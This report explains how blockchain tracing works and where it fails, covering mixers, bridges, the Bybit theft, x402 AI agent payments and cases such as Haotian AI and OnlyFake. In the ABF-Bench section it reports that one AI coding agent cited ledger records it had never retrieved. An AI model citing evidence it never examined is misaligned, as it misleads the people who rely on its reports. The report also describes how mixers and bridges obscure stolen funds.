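A court sentenced the operator of Bitcoin Fog to 150 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*. Keely (2025) reported in *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence* that his lawyers argued on appeal that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in the District of Columbia and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence.

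The appeal court heard the case on 12 May 2026. *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* (Dreid, 2026) reports that the judges seemed unsure how to decide. According to *Sterlingov Appeal*, L33tz and Baydakova's account for a news site that covers financial surveillance, the exchanges about reliability concerned IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections), not the clustering of cryptocurrency addresses. Logins to an account in Sterlingov's name and to accounts that dealt with Bitcoin Fog had come from the same IP address, and the government's expert had called it "likely" that one person was behind them.

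One judge asked how often strangers share an IP address by chance and found no answer in the record. Experts had argued that the shared IP address probably belonged to a VPN, which sends many customers' traffic through the same connection. The prosecution answered that the logins were only a minute apart. In one instance, the person signed in to Sterlingov's account, then to one linked to Bitcoin Fog, then to Sterlingov's again.

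The defence also disputed the tracing from Mt. Gox. The government's diagram shows 36 bitcoin moving from Sterlingov's account to a wallet that investigators couldn't identify, then through several more transfers before reaching Bitcoin Fog. His lawyer, Tor Ekeland, says Sterlingov became the suspect because he had given Mt. Gox his real name when he didn't have to, and "his was the only name they could find". Ekeland has an obvious interest in this account, but the method does have this bias. Tracing leads to people who identified themselves to an exchange, and it may never reveal a more careful person involved in the same events.

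In September 2026 the court upheld the conviction. It found that the government had introduced "sufficiently reliable forensic evidence" to link Sterlingov to the mixer, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. Since the judges' doubts in May concerned the IP addresses, the decision should not be read as endorsing address clustering in particular. A finding that evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear also does not establish an error rate.

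A cluster of addresses that a judge would keep from a jury can still help police get a warrant to search a suspect's computer. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* explains that a search warrant requires probable cause, which is a different standard from the Daubert test for expert testimony. It quotes a federal appeals court that said in 2015 that it had never required warrant applications to rest only on evidence admissible under Daubert.

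### Mixers and joint transactions

The accuracy studies measure how well analysts identify who controls an address. Tracing can also fail when the ledger doesn't show which incoming payment funded which outgoing one.

A mixer deliberately obscures the link between sender and recipient by pooling its customers' coins and paying them out again. If 50 people each deposit one coin and later withdraw one to a new address, an outsider can list the 50 deposits and 50 withdrawals but cannot match them by amount. Without other evidence, each depositor is equally likely to be behind any given withdrawal. Timing or other habits may make some matches more likely, but the blockchain does not record which are correct.

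An investigator can therefore often trace money to a mixer but not through it. The mixer's design determines whether anyone could match deposits to withdrawals. A company such as BestMixer holds its customers' coins, so it may have records that police can seize. Tornado Cash uses cryptography to let a customer prove that they made some earlier deposit without revealing which one, and no operator has a list of matches.

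Joint transactions, or CoinJoins, pool several people's payments in a single Bitcoin transaction, so, as with a mixer, an outsider can't tell which input paid for which output. They also cause clustering errors, because the multi-input heuristic treats all the participants as one party. Fröwis and colleagues explain that it merges the participants' existing clusters as well as the addresses in the transaction. If five strangers with clusters of 200 addresses each take part, software that applies the heuristic without excluding joint transactions produces one cluster of 1,000. A label on any one of those addresses then spreads to the rest.

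Analysts can leave out transactions that look joint, but they have to recognise them first. Schnoering and colleagues instead look for bad merges after clustering. Their method arranges the addresses in each cluster as a tree of smaller groups, based on the pattern of transactions around them. When two large branches have little in common, the analyst can treat the merge between them as suspicious and split the cluster there.

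### Privacy coins, bridges and custodial services

Privacy coins hide information on the ledger. Monero, the best known, conceals the amount of a payment and the recipient's address, and mixes the true source with decoys. This leaves very little data for clustering. Investigators may still see someone exchange bitcoin for Monero, and an exchange with proper KYC checks may know who that person is, but investigators generally cannot follow the money from there as they would on Bitcoin. Purchases in USDC are unaffected because its transfers are visible on the ledgers where it circulates.

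A cross-chain bridge accepts an asset on one ledger and pays out on another. *LOCARD* (Yu and Knottenbelt, 2026) explains that the two ledgers have no explicit link, so an analyst who follows bitcoin to a bridge sees it arrive and then has to look for a payout elsewhere. The payout is usually in a different currency, and its amount reflects the exchange rate and the bridge's fee.

The analyst can search for the matching deposit by time and value. Suppose 20 ether arrives from a bridge, and during the preceding half hour one bitcoin was worth between 25 and 25.5 ether. The deposit was probably between 0.784 and 0.8 bitcoin, or slightly more to cover the fee. If only one deposit in that half hour fits, it is a good candidate, but if 30 fit, the analyst needs other evidence.

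Yu and Knottenbelt get some of that evidence by tracing several payouts together. When they suspect that one person controls a group of receiving addresses, they list the candidate deposits for each payout, trace those deposits backwards, and look for an address that appears in the traces for at least two payouts. That address may belong to the person who funded the whole group, but it may also belong to an exchange that served two unrelated people, so finding it suggests common control without proving it.

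Bridges make tracing slower and less certain, but they don't always stop it. Some bridges publish enough information to match a deposit with its payout. *ABF-Bench* (Yu, Geng and Knottenbelt, 2026) treats a crossing between ledgers as established when an investigator can produce both records.

A custodial service, such as an exchange, also ends the public trail by pooling its customers' money, but unlike Tornado Cash it knows which customer owns what. AI resellers who serve many customers through one account similarly make it hard for developers to tell those customers apart.

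The investigator first has to notice that the money has reached an exchange. Nobody has labelled every exchange, and one that operates without a public name may look like an ordinary busy wallet, so the investigator may keep tracing past it.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.4 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Two months later Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on X that 68.57% of the money (about $960 million) was still traceable, 27.59% (about $386 million) had "gone dark" and 3.84% (about $54 million) was frozen. Most of the money that investigators could no longer trace had gone through mixers.

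These are the victim's own figures from one date, and "traceable" means only that analysts could see where the money was. They could follow more than two thirds of it on the ledger, but exchanges and other firms had frozen less than 4%. Ether and bitcoin have no issuer who can block an address, so a thief who holds the private keys can keep stolen coins at a publicly visible address for years.

### AI agents as investigators

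After a theft like Bybit's, the thieves can make transfers faster than people can read them on the ledger. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes tracing as still largely manual. It and other studies have tested whether AI agents can do the work instead.

Fu and colleagues built their test from 24 security incidents between 2018 and 2025, with 5.05 million Ethereum transfer records. For each case, the agent received between one and 93 known transfers. It could look up an account's payments, inspect transactions, and search for swaps or split sums. It then submitted a list of the transfers it classified as part of the laundering. The difficulty varied widely. The share of transfers in the data that were relevant was 90% in one case, 7.6% in the Bybit case, and 0.7% in another.

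An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved an average precision of 80.82%, so nearly one in five of the transfers it submitted was wrong according to the answer key. That error rate is too high for a prosecutor to use the results unchecked, but they may be good enough to produce leads. The agent's queries returned 84.73% of the relevant transfers, though it did not necessarily include all of those in its answer. On the Bybit case, models with similar precision differed substantially in how many of the relevant transfers they kept after finding them, and in how much text they had to process.

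The answer key came from two earlier studies that had relied on public reports and known addresses, so the scores measure agreement with previous investigators. A thief's own records, if anyone had them, might show that an agent's "mistake" was correct or that everyone had missed a branch.

*ABF-Bench* avoids part of this problem by scoring only movements of money that a program can check against the ledger. Yu and colleagues wrote 31 tasks based on real laundering, including transfers through bridges and deposits into mixers and exchanges. Agents had a limited number of queries and had to cite the records that supported each movement they reported. The answer key stops where the ledger doesn't determine the next step, such as after a mixer or where stolen money joins other money in an account. Agents were not asked to guess which withdrawal matched which deposit or to name anyone.

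The researchers' own agent, which keeps a working memory of its findings, recovered 75% of the movements in the answer key. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, recovered 47% with the same underlying model, so the agent's design made a large difference. Anthropic's Claude Code recovered 10%, mainly because it cited records it had never retrieved. Some of those citations may have been correct, but citing records without opening them would damage an investigator's credibility as a witness.

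Yu and colleagues also ran simple programs that explore transfers in a fixed order. The best of these searched every branch one step at a time and ended with higher recall than any of the agents. Yu and colleagues' own agent found evidence faster at first, but all the agents tended to stop early, particularly on larger tasks. However, the fixed programs recognised none of the custodial services that were not already identified in the task, while Yu and colleagues' agent recognised 89% of them. Of the operations that this agent reported, 98% passed the check against the ledger.

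These results suggest using a simple program to search every branch and an agent to recognise where the money has reached an exchange. *LOCARD* already divides some of the work among separate parts that plan the investigation, retrieve records, and check the findings before the system accepts them. Yu and Knottenbelt also assembled more than 151,000 records of transfers between Bitcoin, Ethereum, Dogecoin and Litecoin in 2025, and they report accurate tracing on selected parts of the Bybit laundering where the correct answers were known. Those parts do not include the 27.59% that Zhou described as dark.

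## What do AI payments made on a public ledger reveal?

Investigators developed their tracing methods for thefts, ransoms and drug markets. The x402 protocol, which the exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, offers a direct test of how well those methods work for AI payments. When software buys a model's answer through x402, the purchase leaves a stablecoin transfer on a public ledger. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the foundation behind the protocol launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google.

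The name comes from HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange requests. A server that can't find a page answers with code 404. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and it went almost unused after 1997 because the web had no cheap way to collect tiny sums, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts. (The title asks what AI agents are buying.)

### One payment, step by step

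Suppose a developer puts 20 USDC in a wallet for an AI coding agent. The agent must pay a seller 8 cents to have a stronger model check some code.

1. The agent's software sends a request to the seller's server.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the tokens it accepts.
3. The software uses the wallet's private key to sign an authorisation for a transfer of 0.08 USDC to that address. It then repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
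4. A facilitator, the company that handles the ledger side of the payment, checks the authorisation, submits it and pays the transaction fee.
5. The server delivers the answer.

Hodge (2026) points out in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the tracing company TRM Labs, that no person approves the purchase between the signature and the submission. The buyer also doesn't need an account with the seller or an API key. A developer that sells prepaid credit usually has the customer's name, but an x402 seller may have only a wallet address.

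A card would be impractical for an 8-cent purchase because the fee would be about 30 cents, based on a standard US rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents cited by Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. They also studied problems that developers had reported in this kind of software, and found that some projects had fixed payment failures by withholding the service until the transfer went through. Without that safeguard, a seller can deliver an answer with no corresponding payment on the ledger.

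### What an outsider can see

Most x402 payments settle on Base, a ledger that Coinbase incubated and that works much like Ethereum. Anyone can look up the 8-cent payment there.

| On the ledger | Not on the ledger |
|---|---|
| The payer's and the seller's addresses | Who controls either address |
| The amount and the token | What the buyer asked for |
| The time | Whether the seller delivered |
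| The facilitator's address | Whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person paid |

The facilitator submits the transaction, so its address appears as the sender, and the payer's address appears only in the details of the transfer. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base over 280 days. They found 491,587 paying addresses, but an analyst who mistook senders for customers would have counted only 129 customers.

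On a public ledger, a seller can see a customer's payments to rival sellers, which card billing hides. A company that catches an x402 customer misusing its model can look up the customer's address and list every other seller that address has paid. The customer can avoid this by creating a new wallet. Ling and colleagues found that 72.64% of paying addresses were active on only one day. The 40 busiest receiving addresses had almost no payers in common, and a typical pair had none, so an investigator would find few shared customers.

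Sellers are, in principle, easier to name than buyers. Coinbase runs a public catalogue of x402 services in which each listing gives the address to pay. Meiklejohn and colleagues had to transact with Bitcoin services to label their addresses, but many x402 sellers label themselves. However, the 25,163 listings for Base gave only 811 distinct addresses, and 624 of those had ever received a payment, about 0.5% of the 116,781 addresses that received x402 payments. Much of the catalogue is also padding. Two addresses accounted for 77.48% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them, and only 474 of the 910 websites listed still replied to a request with a price.

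### Picking out the x402 payments

An x402 payment is not labeled as such on the ledger. The buyer and seller exchange the request and the 402 reply between themselves, and the ledger records only an ordinary USDC transfer that someone other than the payer submitted with the payer's permission. Other businesses use the same kind of transfer for other purposes.

Ling and colleagues therefore required both that the USDC contract had recorded the use of a signed authorisation and that the submitting address belonged to a known x402 facilitator. They took the facilitators from two independently maintained lists, which agreed on 29 of 30 names.

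Using either condition alone greatly overstates the total. Between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, the USDC contract on Base recorded 140.3 million authorised transfers worth $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever submitted an authorised transfer would give $42.3 billion, because those addresses also handle unrelated trading and company funds. Applying both conditions, Ling and colleagues counted 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. The second condition removed only 2.5% of the authorised transfers, but these made up 94% of the total value.

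### Buyers who pay themselves

A real purchase moves money to someone else. Ling and colleagues sorted the payments by whether the ledger gave any reason to doubt this.

| Class | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

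A payment is fictitious if the payer and the recipient are the same address, or if both belong to a group of linked addresses that never sends any of the money out. It is internal if both belong to a linked group that sends at least some of the money out. Any other payment is unattributed, which means only that the researchers found no link between payer and recipient.

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of one another. Their first deposits came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so an investigator could send those exchanges a legal order to find out who ran the wallets, as with stolen bitcoin.

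The largest internal group belongs to an operator called lnpay. One address put in 10,000 USDC and gave 337 wallets 40 or 50 USDC each. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to lnpay's receiving address. The receiving address took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the funding address, so only $6,917 left the circle.

People have an incentive to inflate payment counts because public websites rank x402 services by them and promoters of some crypto tokens cite them as evidence of popularity. Inflating the count also costs almost nothing, because the facilitator pays the transaction fee. Ling and colleagues estimate the fees for all 136.7 million payments at about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. The daily count began its largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator started charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, though some of the big operators were winding down in the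 same weeks.

All this hides the real customers from investigators and distorts any estimate of how many there are. When Ling and colleagues grouped paying addresses by operator, three operators accounted for at least half of the payments. Before grouping, the market looked fairly broad, with the 112 busiest addresses making just over half of the payments.

### When a shared source of funds misleads

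Clustering by inputs doesn't work on an account-based ledger, so investigators look at where a wallet's first money came from. If one address puts 50 USDC into each of 300 new wallets, they normally suspect that one person controls all 300. Researchers who study fake trading have repeatedly found a shared funding source to be among the strongest clues.

Wallets funded from the same account may belong to different people, because some companies run wallets for their customers' AI agents and top them all up from a single company account. A platform with 300 customers leaves the same pattern as one person with 300 wallets. If one customer used a model to plan a cyberattack, an analyst who merged the wallets would wrongly connect the other 299 customers to it. On Solana, a second ledger that Ling and colleagues examined in less detail, one address first funded 56.59% of all x402 payers, or about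 128,500 wallets. This alone can't establish whether the wallets belong to one operator or to a platform's many customers.

Ling and colleagues dealt with the problem by tracing payments after the sale. A platform that tops up its customers' wallets ordinarily has no reason to get the money back from the sellers. If a seller's takings return to the account that funded the buyers, someone has made a second, deliberate transfer to send them there. They also linked wallets only when the funding address dealt almost exclusively with one group of wallets and one seller, which kept them from treating all of an exchange's customers as one group.

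The three largest internal groups each had a further sign of common control. In one, 70.33% of the wallets made their first payment on the same day, and in another, the money came back 16 seconds after it went out. Even if every group without such extra evidence consisted of independent customers, the fictitious and internal classes would still make up 72.38% of all payments, down from 84.98%.

A platform could legitimately host its customers' wallets, sell those customers AI services and move the revenue back to its own treasury. The ledger would show funds moving in a circle even though real people had bought something. Ling and colleagues allow for this, and they do not claim that lnpay or the other operators lack genuine business outside the ledger. They argue that such transfers resemble entries in a payment company's own books, which nobody would count as separate sales.

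### How much was real?

Independent sellers received between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure includes every payment that isn't provably fictitious, and it would drop to $12.8 million if the internal payments are also circular. The lower figure, about $670 a day, includes only payments to sellers in Coinbase's catalogue from payers with no detected link to them.

Catalogued sellers received about $13.3 million, nearly 99% of it from fictitious or internal payments. Even the remaining $187,861 isn't a guaranteed minimum for genuine payments, because a careful operator could avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source. The true total could also be far higher, since many honest sellers may never have joined the catalogue. This range is too wide to give a useful estimate of the market's size, but it does show that independent parties exchanged at most about $20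 million in nine months. That is less than the cost of renting 10,000 H100s for five weeks at the $2.74 rate.

Ling and colleagues tried to narrow the range by having seven people judge 500 payers from their behaviour, then training models on the 438 clear cases. The models classified 87.82% of the unattributed payers as fake. This is weak evidence because real AI agents also make frequent, identical, tiny payments, and the judges may have mistaken some of them for fakes.

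### Did an AI agent pay?

The buyer in a genuine sale may be an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. Hodge started with 198.9 million payments, worth $52.7 million, made on the Base, Solana and Polygon ledgers since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.62 million. Hodge then applied two tests to estimate how much of that came from agents.

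Payers passed the looser test if their payments went through a facilitator, averaged less than a dollar and varied in amount. To pass the stricter test, they also had to have kept this up for months, and either have paid more than one seller or appear in a public registry of agents. Payers who passed the looser test accounted for 7.5% of the screened money (roughly $1.9 million), and those who passed the stricter one accounted for 0.6% (roughly $154,000).

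Both tests assume that an agent buys from several services while a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge concedes that this may miss agents that use a single service. The tests could also misclassify a simple script as an agent, since a script that pays for a model by the token would pay varying amounts. Nobody has a list of known agent wallets to check either test against, so the percentages show only how much of the activity fits one idea of how agents behave.

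Ling and colleagues also measured how strongly each payer's activity rose and fell over the day, on a scale where zero means a constant rate around the clock. Payers of catalogued services with no known operator had a median of 0.79, compared with 0.08 for the fictitious payers. A randomly chosen payer from the first group scores higher than one from the second 85% of the time. A daily rhythm suggests that people are starting the work, even if an agent makes the payments.

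The registry of agents doesn't establish who is responsible either. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities across 26 ledgers in August 2026, but registration is voluntary and nobody verifies claims of ownership. An investigator can use an entry as a lead, much like an address in a forum signature.

### What the agents are buying

In *North America: Inside the Growth of Agentic Commerce*, Chainalysis counted 138.5 million x402 transactions on Base up to the end of September 2026, according to *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Grigera Naón reports that more than 87% of those payments were for less than 10 cents.

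The largest category was inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. FintecDaily reports that wallets in the United States made 88.1% of the inference payments and wallets in China 0.1%. Chainalysis attributes the low Chinese share to the free models available there. But Chinese wallets made about 90% of payments for checking code, mostly to one service that looks for flaws in smart contracts. The ledger would show the same entry whether the buyer used the service's findings to repair a contract or to steal from one.

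These geographic figures don't reliably show whether barred customers are getting access, because an address doesn't record its owner's nationality and Chainalysis must infer it from other data. A developer in China whose agent uses a wallet on an American platform might well appear as American. The 0.1% figure therefore can't rule out that people in China are buying American models through x402.

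Chainalysis also found that the median time from a new wallet's first deposit to its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Grigera Naón interprets this as a sign that developers now fund agents for actual work. That is plausible, but an operator who fills hundreds of wallets to pay himself would produce the same pattern. Either way, Circle would have very little time to block a suspicious wallet before it starts spending.

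crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that payments above $1 rose from about 49% of the value in 2025 to roughly 95% in early 2026, which Chainalysis saw as a move beyond small experiments. This finding is less convincing as a sign of serious use. Hodge found that a single payment contract dominated payments by value on Base during the first half of 2026, and a few large users of that contract might explain much of the rise.

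### Why the counts disagree

| Count | Ledgers | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana | September 2025 to June 2026 | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Hodge, for TRM Labs | Base, Solana, Polygon | From May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base | 30 days in summer 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 |
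| Chainalysis, as reported by FintecDaily | Base, Solana and others | To September 2026 | Over 165 million | Over $50 million |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different dates and ledgers, and partly because they use different rules for recognising a payment. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million payments on Base by late June. Jin and colleagues found another 11.6 million in one month, which would bring the total to at least 148 million by early August. Chainalysis reports only 138.5 million on the same ledger at the end of September, so it must leave out payments that the others include. The crypto trading firm Keyrock, whose figures OpenZeppelin (2026) quotes, counted more broadly and attributed $73 million to AI agents in the year to April 2026.

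The same data can also fit quite different markets. Jin and colleagues counted 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers, and describe a broad base of sellers offering small services. This is hard to reconcile with a catalogue in which fewer than 500 websites still quoted a price. An operator can create receiving addresses as easily as paying ones, so many of the 84,314 sellers may not be separate businesses.

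Chainalysis and TRM Labs sell tracing software, so both gain if banks and sellers believe that agent payments need monitoring. Hodge's article ends with a call for "agentic compliance", but its main result makes the market look tiny, which a company seeking business would have little reason to invent. Growth figures from Chainalysis deserve more suspicion, particularly where the company counts payments without checking whether the payer and the seller are the same party. Ling and colleagues have no tracing product to promote in their paper, and they plan to release their data and code so that others can repeat the count.

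### Routers and running tabs

Hodge found that by the middle of 2026, money for AI services was flowing through a payment router instead of going to a single seller. A router collects payments and passes them on to the businesses that provide the services. If it forwards each payment separately on the ledger, an outsider can follow the money one step further. If it pools the money and settles with sellers later, the ledger shows only that a buyer paid the router. Only the router's own records then show which service the buyer used, as with deposits at an exchange.

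Running tabs also hide detail. The Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402, lets a buyer lock up a sum on a ledger, use a service many times and settle afterwards. Dune's *agentic payments*, the documentation for a public dataset, explains that the metering between deposit and settlement happens off the ledger. Suppose an agent locks up $5 and makes 400 requests at a cent each. An outsider might see only the deposit and a $4 settlement, while x402's usual method would leave 400 dated entries. Some x402 sellers also accept a single payment for a batch of purchases. These arrangements save on fees, so the detail visible today may shrink as the market grows, even if no one is trying to hide payments.

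### Renting chips with tokens

Some markets for computing power also settle on public ledgers, and they can reveal more about the purchase than x402 does. On Akash, a customer posts an order listing the memory and number of processors or graphics chips needed. Owners of spare machines bid for the order, and the customer's deposit pays the winner for as long as the lease runs. An outsider can read the two addresses, the hardware requested, the price and the duration. The job stays private because the customer sends the software directly to the machine's owner.

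Lease records on a public ledger could help establish how much computing took place when someone suspects undeclared training. For example, leases on 64 H100s for 30 days add up to 46,080 chip-hours. The records wouldn't show whether the chips trained a model, answered requests or sat idle, and a customer could spread the leases over many addresses. That total is also small compared with the 21.6 million chip-hours that 10,000 H100s provide in 90 days.

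Render, which began as a market for producing 3D graphics, records less on its ledger. It destroys tokens as customers pay for work and issues new ones to the owners of the machines. The ledger shows the total destroyed and the rewards issued, but not which files a customer sent.

Akash has also let customers pay by card, with a company managing the wallet for them. The lease is still public, but the wallet's money comes from the company, and the customer's name is in the card records.

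## Has blockchain tracing caught people who sell criminal AI tools or steal compute?

Analysts have traced millions of dollars to people who sell AI tools to fraudsters, and US courts have convicted one such seller and one man who stole cloud computing on a large scale. But the US Department of Justice didn't credit blockchain tracing with finding either man when it announced the convictions. Investigators also had ample evidence from undercover purchases, company records and the culprits' own carelessness.

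### Haotian AI

Haotian AI is a program that replaces a person's face with someone else's during a live video call. Its sellers advertise in Chinese on Telegram channels that cater to scam operators. The journalist Joseph Cox spent weeks persuading them to sell him a copy for his 404 Media article *‘HELLO BOSS’* (May 2026). The program costs $1,998 a year, plus $498 for a model of one face, according to *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a translation of Cox's article by the Vietnamese anti-scam group ChongLuaDao. The sellers wanted payment in USDT on the Tron ledger.

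The purchase gave Cox a payment address, which he passed to Chainalysis. Meiklejohn and colleagues had used the same method to label Bitcoin services. Chainalysis found that the wallet had handled over $253,000 since 6 January 2026, and traced more than $4 million into Haotian's wallets since October 2023. At the price Cox paid, $4 million would be about 1,600 sales. *Haotian AI*, a post on the fraud-prevention blog Frank on Fraud, reports prices from $1,200 to $9,900, so the true number could be between about 400 and 3,300.

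The blog also describes an advertisement made up of screenshots that appear to show customers' payments to Haotian. The amount and time of a transfer can be enough to find it on a public ledger, so investigators may be able to start tracing from such an advertisement without buying anything from the seller.

Chainalysis also found that Haotian's wallets had heavy dealings with HuionePay, a payment firm in Cambodia's Huione Group, and with money launderers and other suppliers to scammers. The US Treasury had already cut Huione off from the American financial system over money laundering, so Huione was unlikely to give investigators its customers' names.

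The evidence about where the sellers work came from outside the blockchain. ChongLuaDao's founder, Ngo Minh Hieu, gave 404 Media screenshots in which Haotian offered to install its software in person in parts of Cambodia, and a video that seems to show its staff doing so in a Phnom Penh office. The article reports no arrest. Haotian's main Telegram channel disappeared in December 2025, but the sellers carried on.

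Even with names, prosecutors would have to prove that the sellers knew their customers were scammers or deliberately ignored it, as the former prosecutor Erin West told 404 Media. Payments from known scam wallets could help show who the customers were, but prosecutors would probably need messages or advertisements to show what the sellers knew.

### The marketplaces and other sellers

US authorities have had more success against the businesses that handle the money. In 2026 they seized computer systems that the Huione Group used to launder money. Investigators had repeatedly traced the proceeds of online fraud to addresses attributed to Huione, according to the IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group*. One part of the group, Huione Guarantee, allegedly ran Telegram channels where criminals discussed illegal goods and services, and held payments in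 escrow until both sides were satisfied. The U.S. Department of Justice thanked Chainalysis and a competitor, Elliptic, for information in *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure*.

Here the authorities do say that they used tracing, but the seizure targeted a payment network, not the people who write or sell the AI tools, and those people can move. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence told a US Senate committee that when Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, the vendors who had used them continued on other platforms with little interruption.

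*Deceptive by Design* (2026), a report by C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined two more suppliers that took cryptocurrency and advertised on Telegram. It concluded that a Singapore company, HiSeven, probably ran one of them, 007TG. It couldn't establish who owned the other, KT, because no registered company matched the one KT claimed to be. One 007TG product uses more than 20 AI models from American, French and Chinese developers to produce reports on scam workers, some of whom are trafficking victims. An outsider couldn't tell from a scammer's payment to 007TG which of those models the scammer had used.

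### OnlyFake

Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website called OnlyFake that produced images of fake passports and driving licences. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) reports that he first edited the documents by hand, then built a site that filled in templates automatically, and later added generative AI. The AI supplied only the faces and backgrounds. Customers paid about $15 per image in cryptocurrency and could order up to 1,000 images at once.

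*Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* ("From grandfather's apartment to the attention of the UN"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of Cox's interview with Nazarenko, gives the order of events. Cox exposed the site in early 2024, after using one of its fake documents to open an account at the exchange OKX. Nazarenko panicked, destroyed his laptop, deleted his personal email and bought a new phone. In May the FBI began making test purchases and received fake American passports, driving licences and a Social Security card.

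The FBI's purchases probably gave it at least one of OnlyFake's addresses. Nazarenko cashed out through an exchange account in his own name, although he sold fake IDs that customers could use to open accounts under false names. The FBI may therefore have been able to trace the money from its purchases to him, even though he had destroyed his laptop.

It isn't clear that the FBI found the creator of OnlyFake by tracing payments. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* describes the cryptocurrency payments but doesn't mention tracing them. Agents could also have identified him through his Telegram accounts or the company that hosted the website.

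Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025. He pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiracy to commit fraud with identity documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June the judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, as Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports.

The forfeited sum is not a reliable measure of how many fakes he sold. At $15 each, it would equal the price of 80,000 images, while the U.S. Department of Justice counted at least 10,000. The site may have made many more than the department could count, or some of the cryptocurrency may have risen in value after customers paid.

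OnlyFake also threatened the last step of tracing, because an exchange that accepts a forged passport gives investigators a false name. Haotian's sellers have also moved into defeating identity checks, and in April 2026 they advertised a tool that controls an artificial face in front of a webcam so that the user can pass an exchange's selfie check.

### Charles Parks and the stolen compute

Charles O. Parks III, of Nebraska, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two large cloud companies between January and August 2021 without paying for it. He used it to mine cryptocurrency, earning new coins for adding blocks to ledgers. Mining on other people's computers without permission is called cryptojacking.

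The U.S. Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* explains that Parks opened numerous accounts under different names, some with email addresses from his companies MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC. He persuaded the providers to raise his limits. He told one that he was building a training company that would "serve 10,000 students simultaneously", but neither the company nor the students existed. When the providers asked about his odd data use and growing unpaid bills, he put them off.

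The mining produced nearly $1 million in ether, litecoin, Monero and other coins, or at most 29 cents for each dollar of computing, so anyone paying full price would have lost money. Parks moved the proceeds through exchanges, an online payment company, bank accounts and a marketplace for non-fungible tokens (NFTs, unique tokens traded as collectibles). He arranged the transfers to avoid the reports that US law requires for certain transactions. He then bought a Mercedes, jewellery and first-class hotel rooms.

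In December 2024, Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carried a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison. In August 2025, a judge sentenced him to a year and a day. He also had to forfeit $500,000 and the Mercedes, and the court postponed deciding how much he must repay the providers.

In its account, the department doesn't explain how investigators reconstructed the laundering. Payouts in ether and litecoin, unlike those in Monero, would have been easy to see on the ledger, and the exchanges and banks had their own records. Parks never paid the cloud companies, so the theft itself left no payment to trace. Those companies had the unpaid bills and the accounts, some of which used his own companies' domain names. He also boasted on YouTube about a "really nice crypto script" that had let him stop working after ten days.

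A thief who used the same computing for AI would leave even fewer traces on a ledger. Parks used stolen computing to mine coins, which he then had to sell, whereas training a model produces a file. At AWS's higher August 2026 price, $3.5 million buys about 674,000 H100-hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for four weeks. The thief could do that without making or receiving any transfers, so the provider's records would be the main evidence.

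### Do scams that buy AI take more money?

Once Chainalysis has labelled the wallets of sellers such as Haotian, it can see which scams have paid them. In her testimony, Burns Koven compared scams that had visible payments to Chinese AI vendors with scams that had none. The vendors, many of them on Telegram, sell face-swapping software, other deepfake tools and language models.

| | Payment to an AI vendor found | No payment found | Ratio |
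|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Burns Koven takes this as a sign that AI lets scammers handle more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures fit the first explanation better. Daily takings and daily transfers differ between the two groups by almost the same factor, so the typical payment seems to be similar in both, at around $135. This check is rough because it divides a median by an average.

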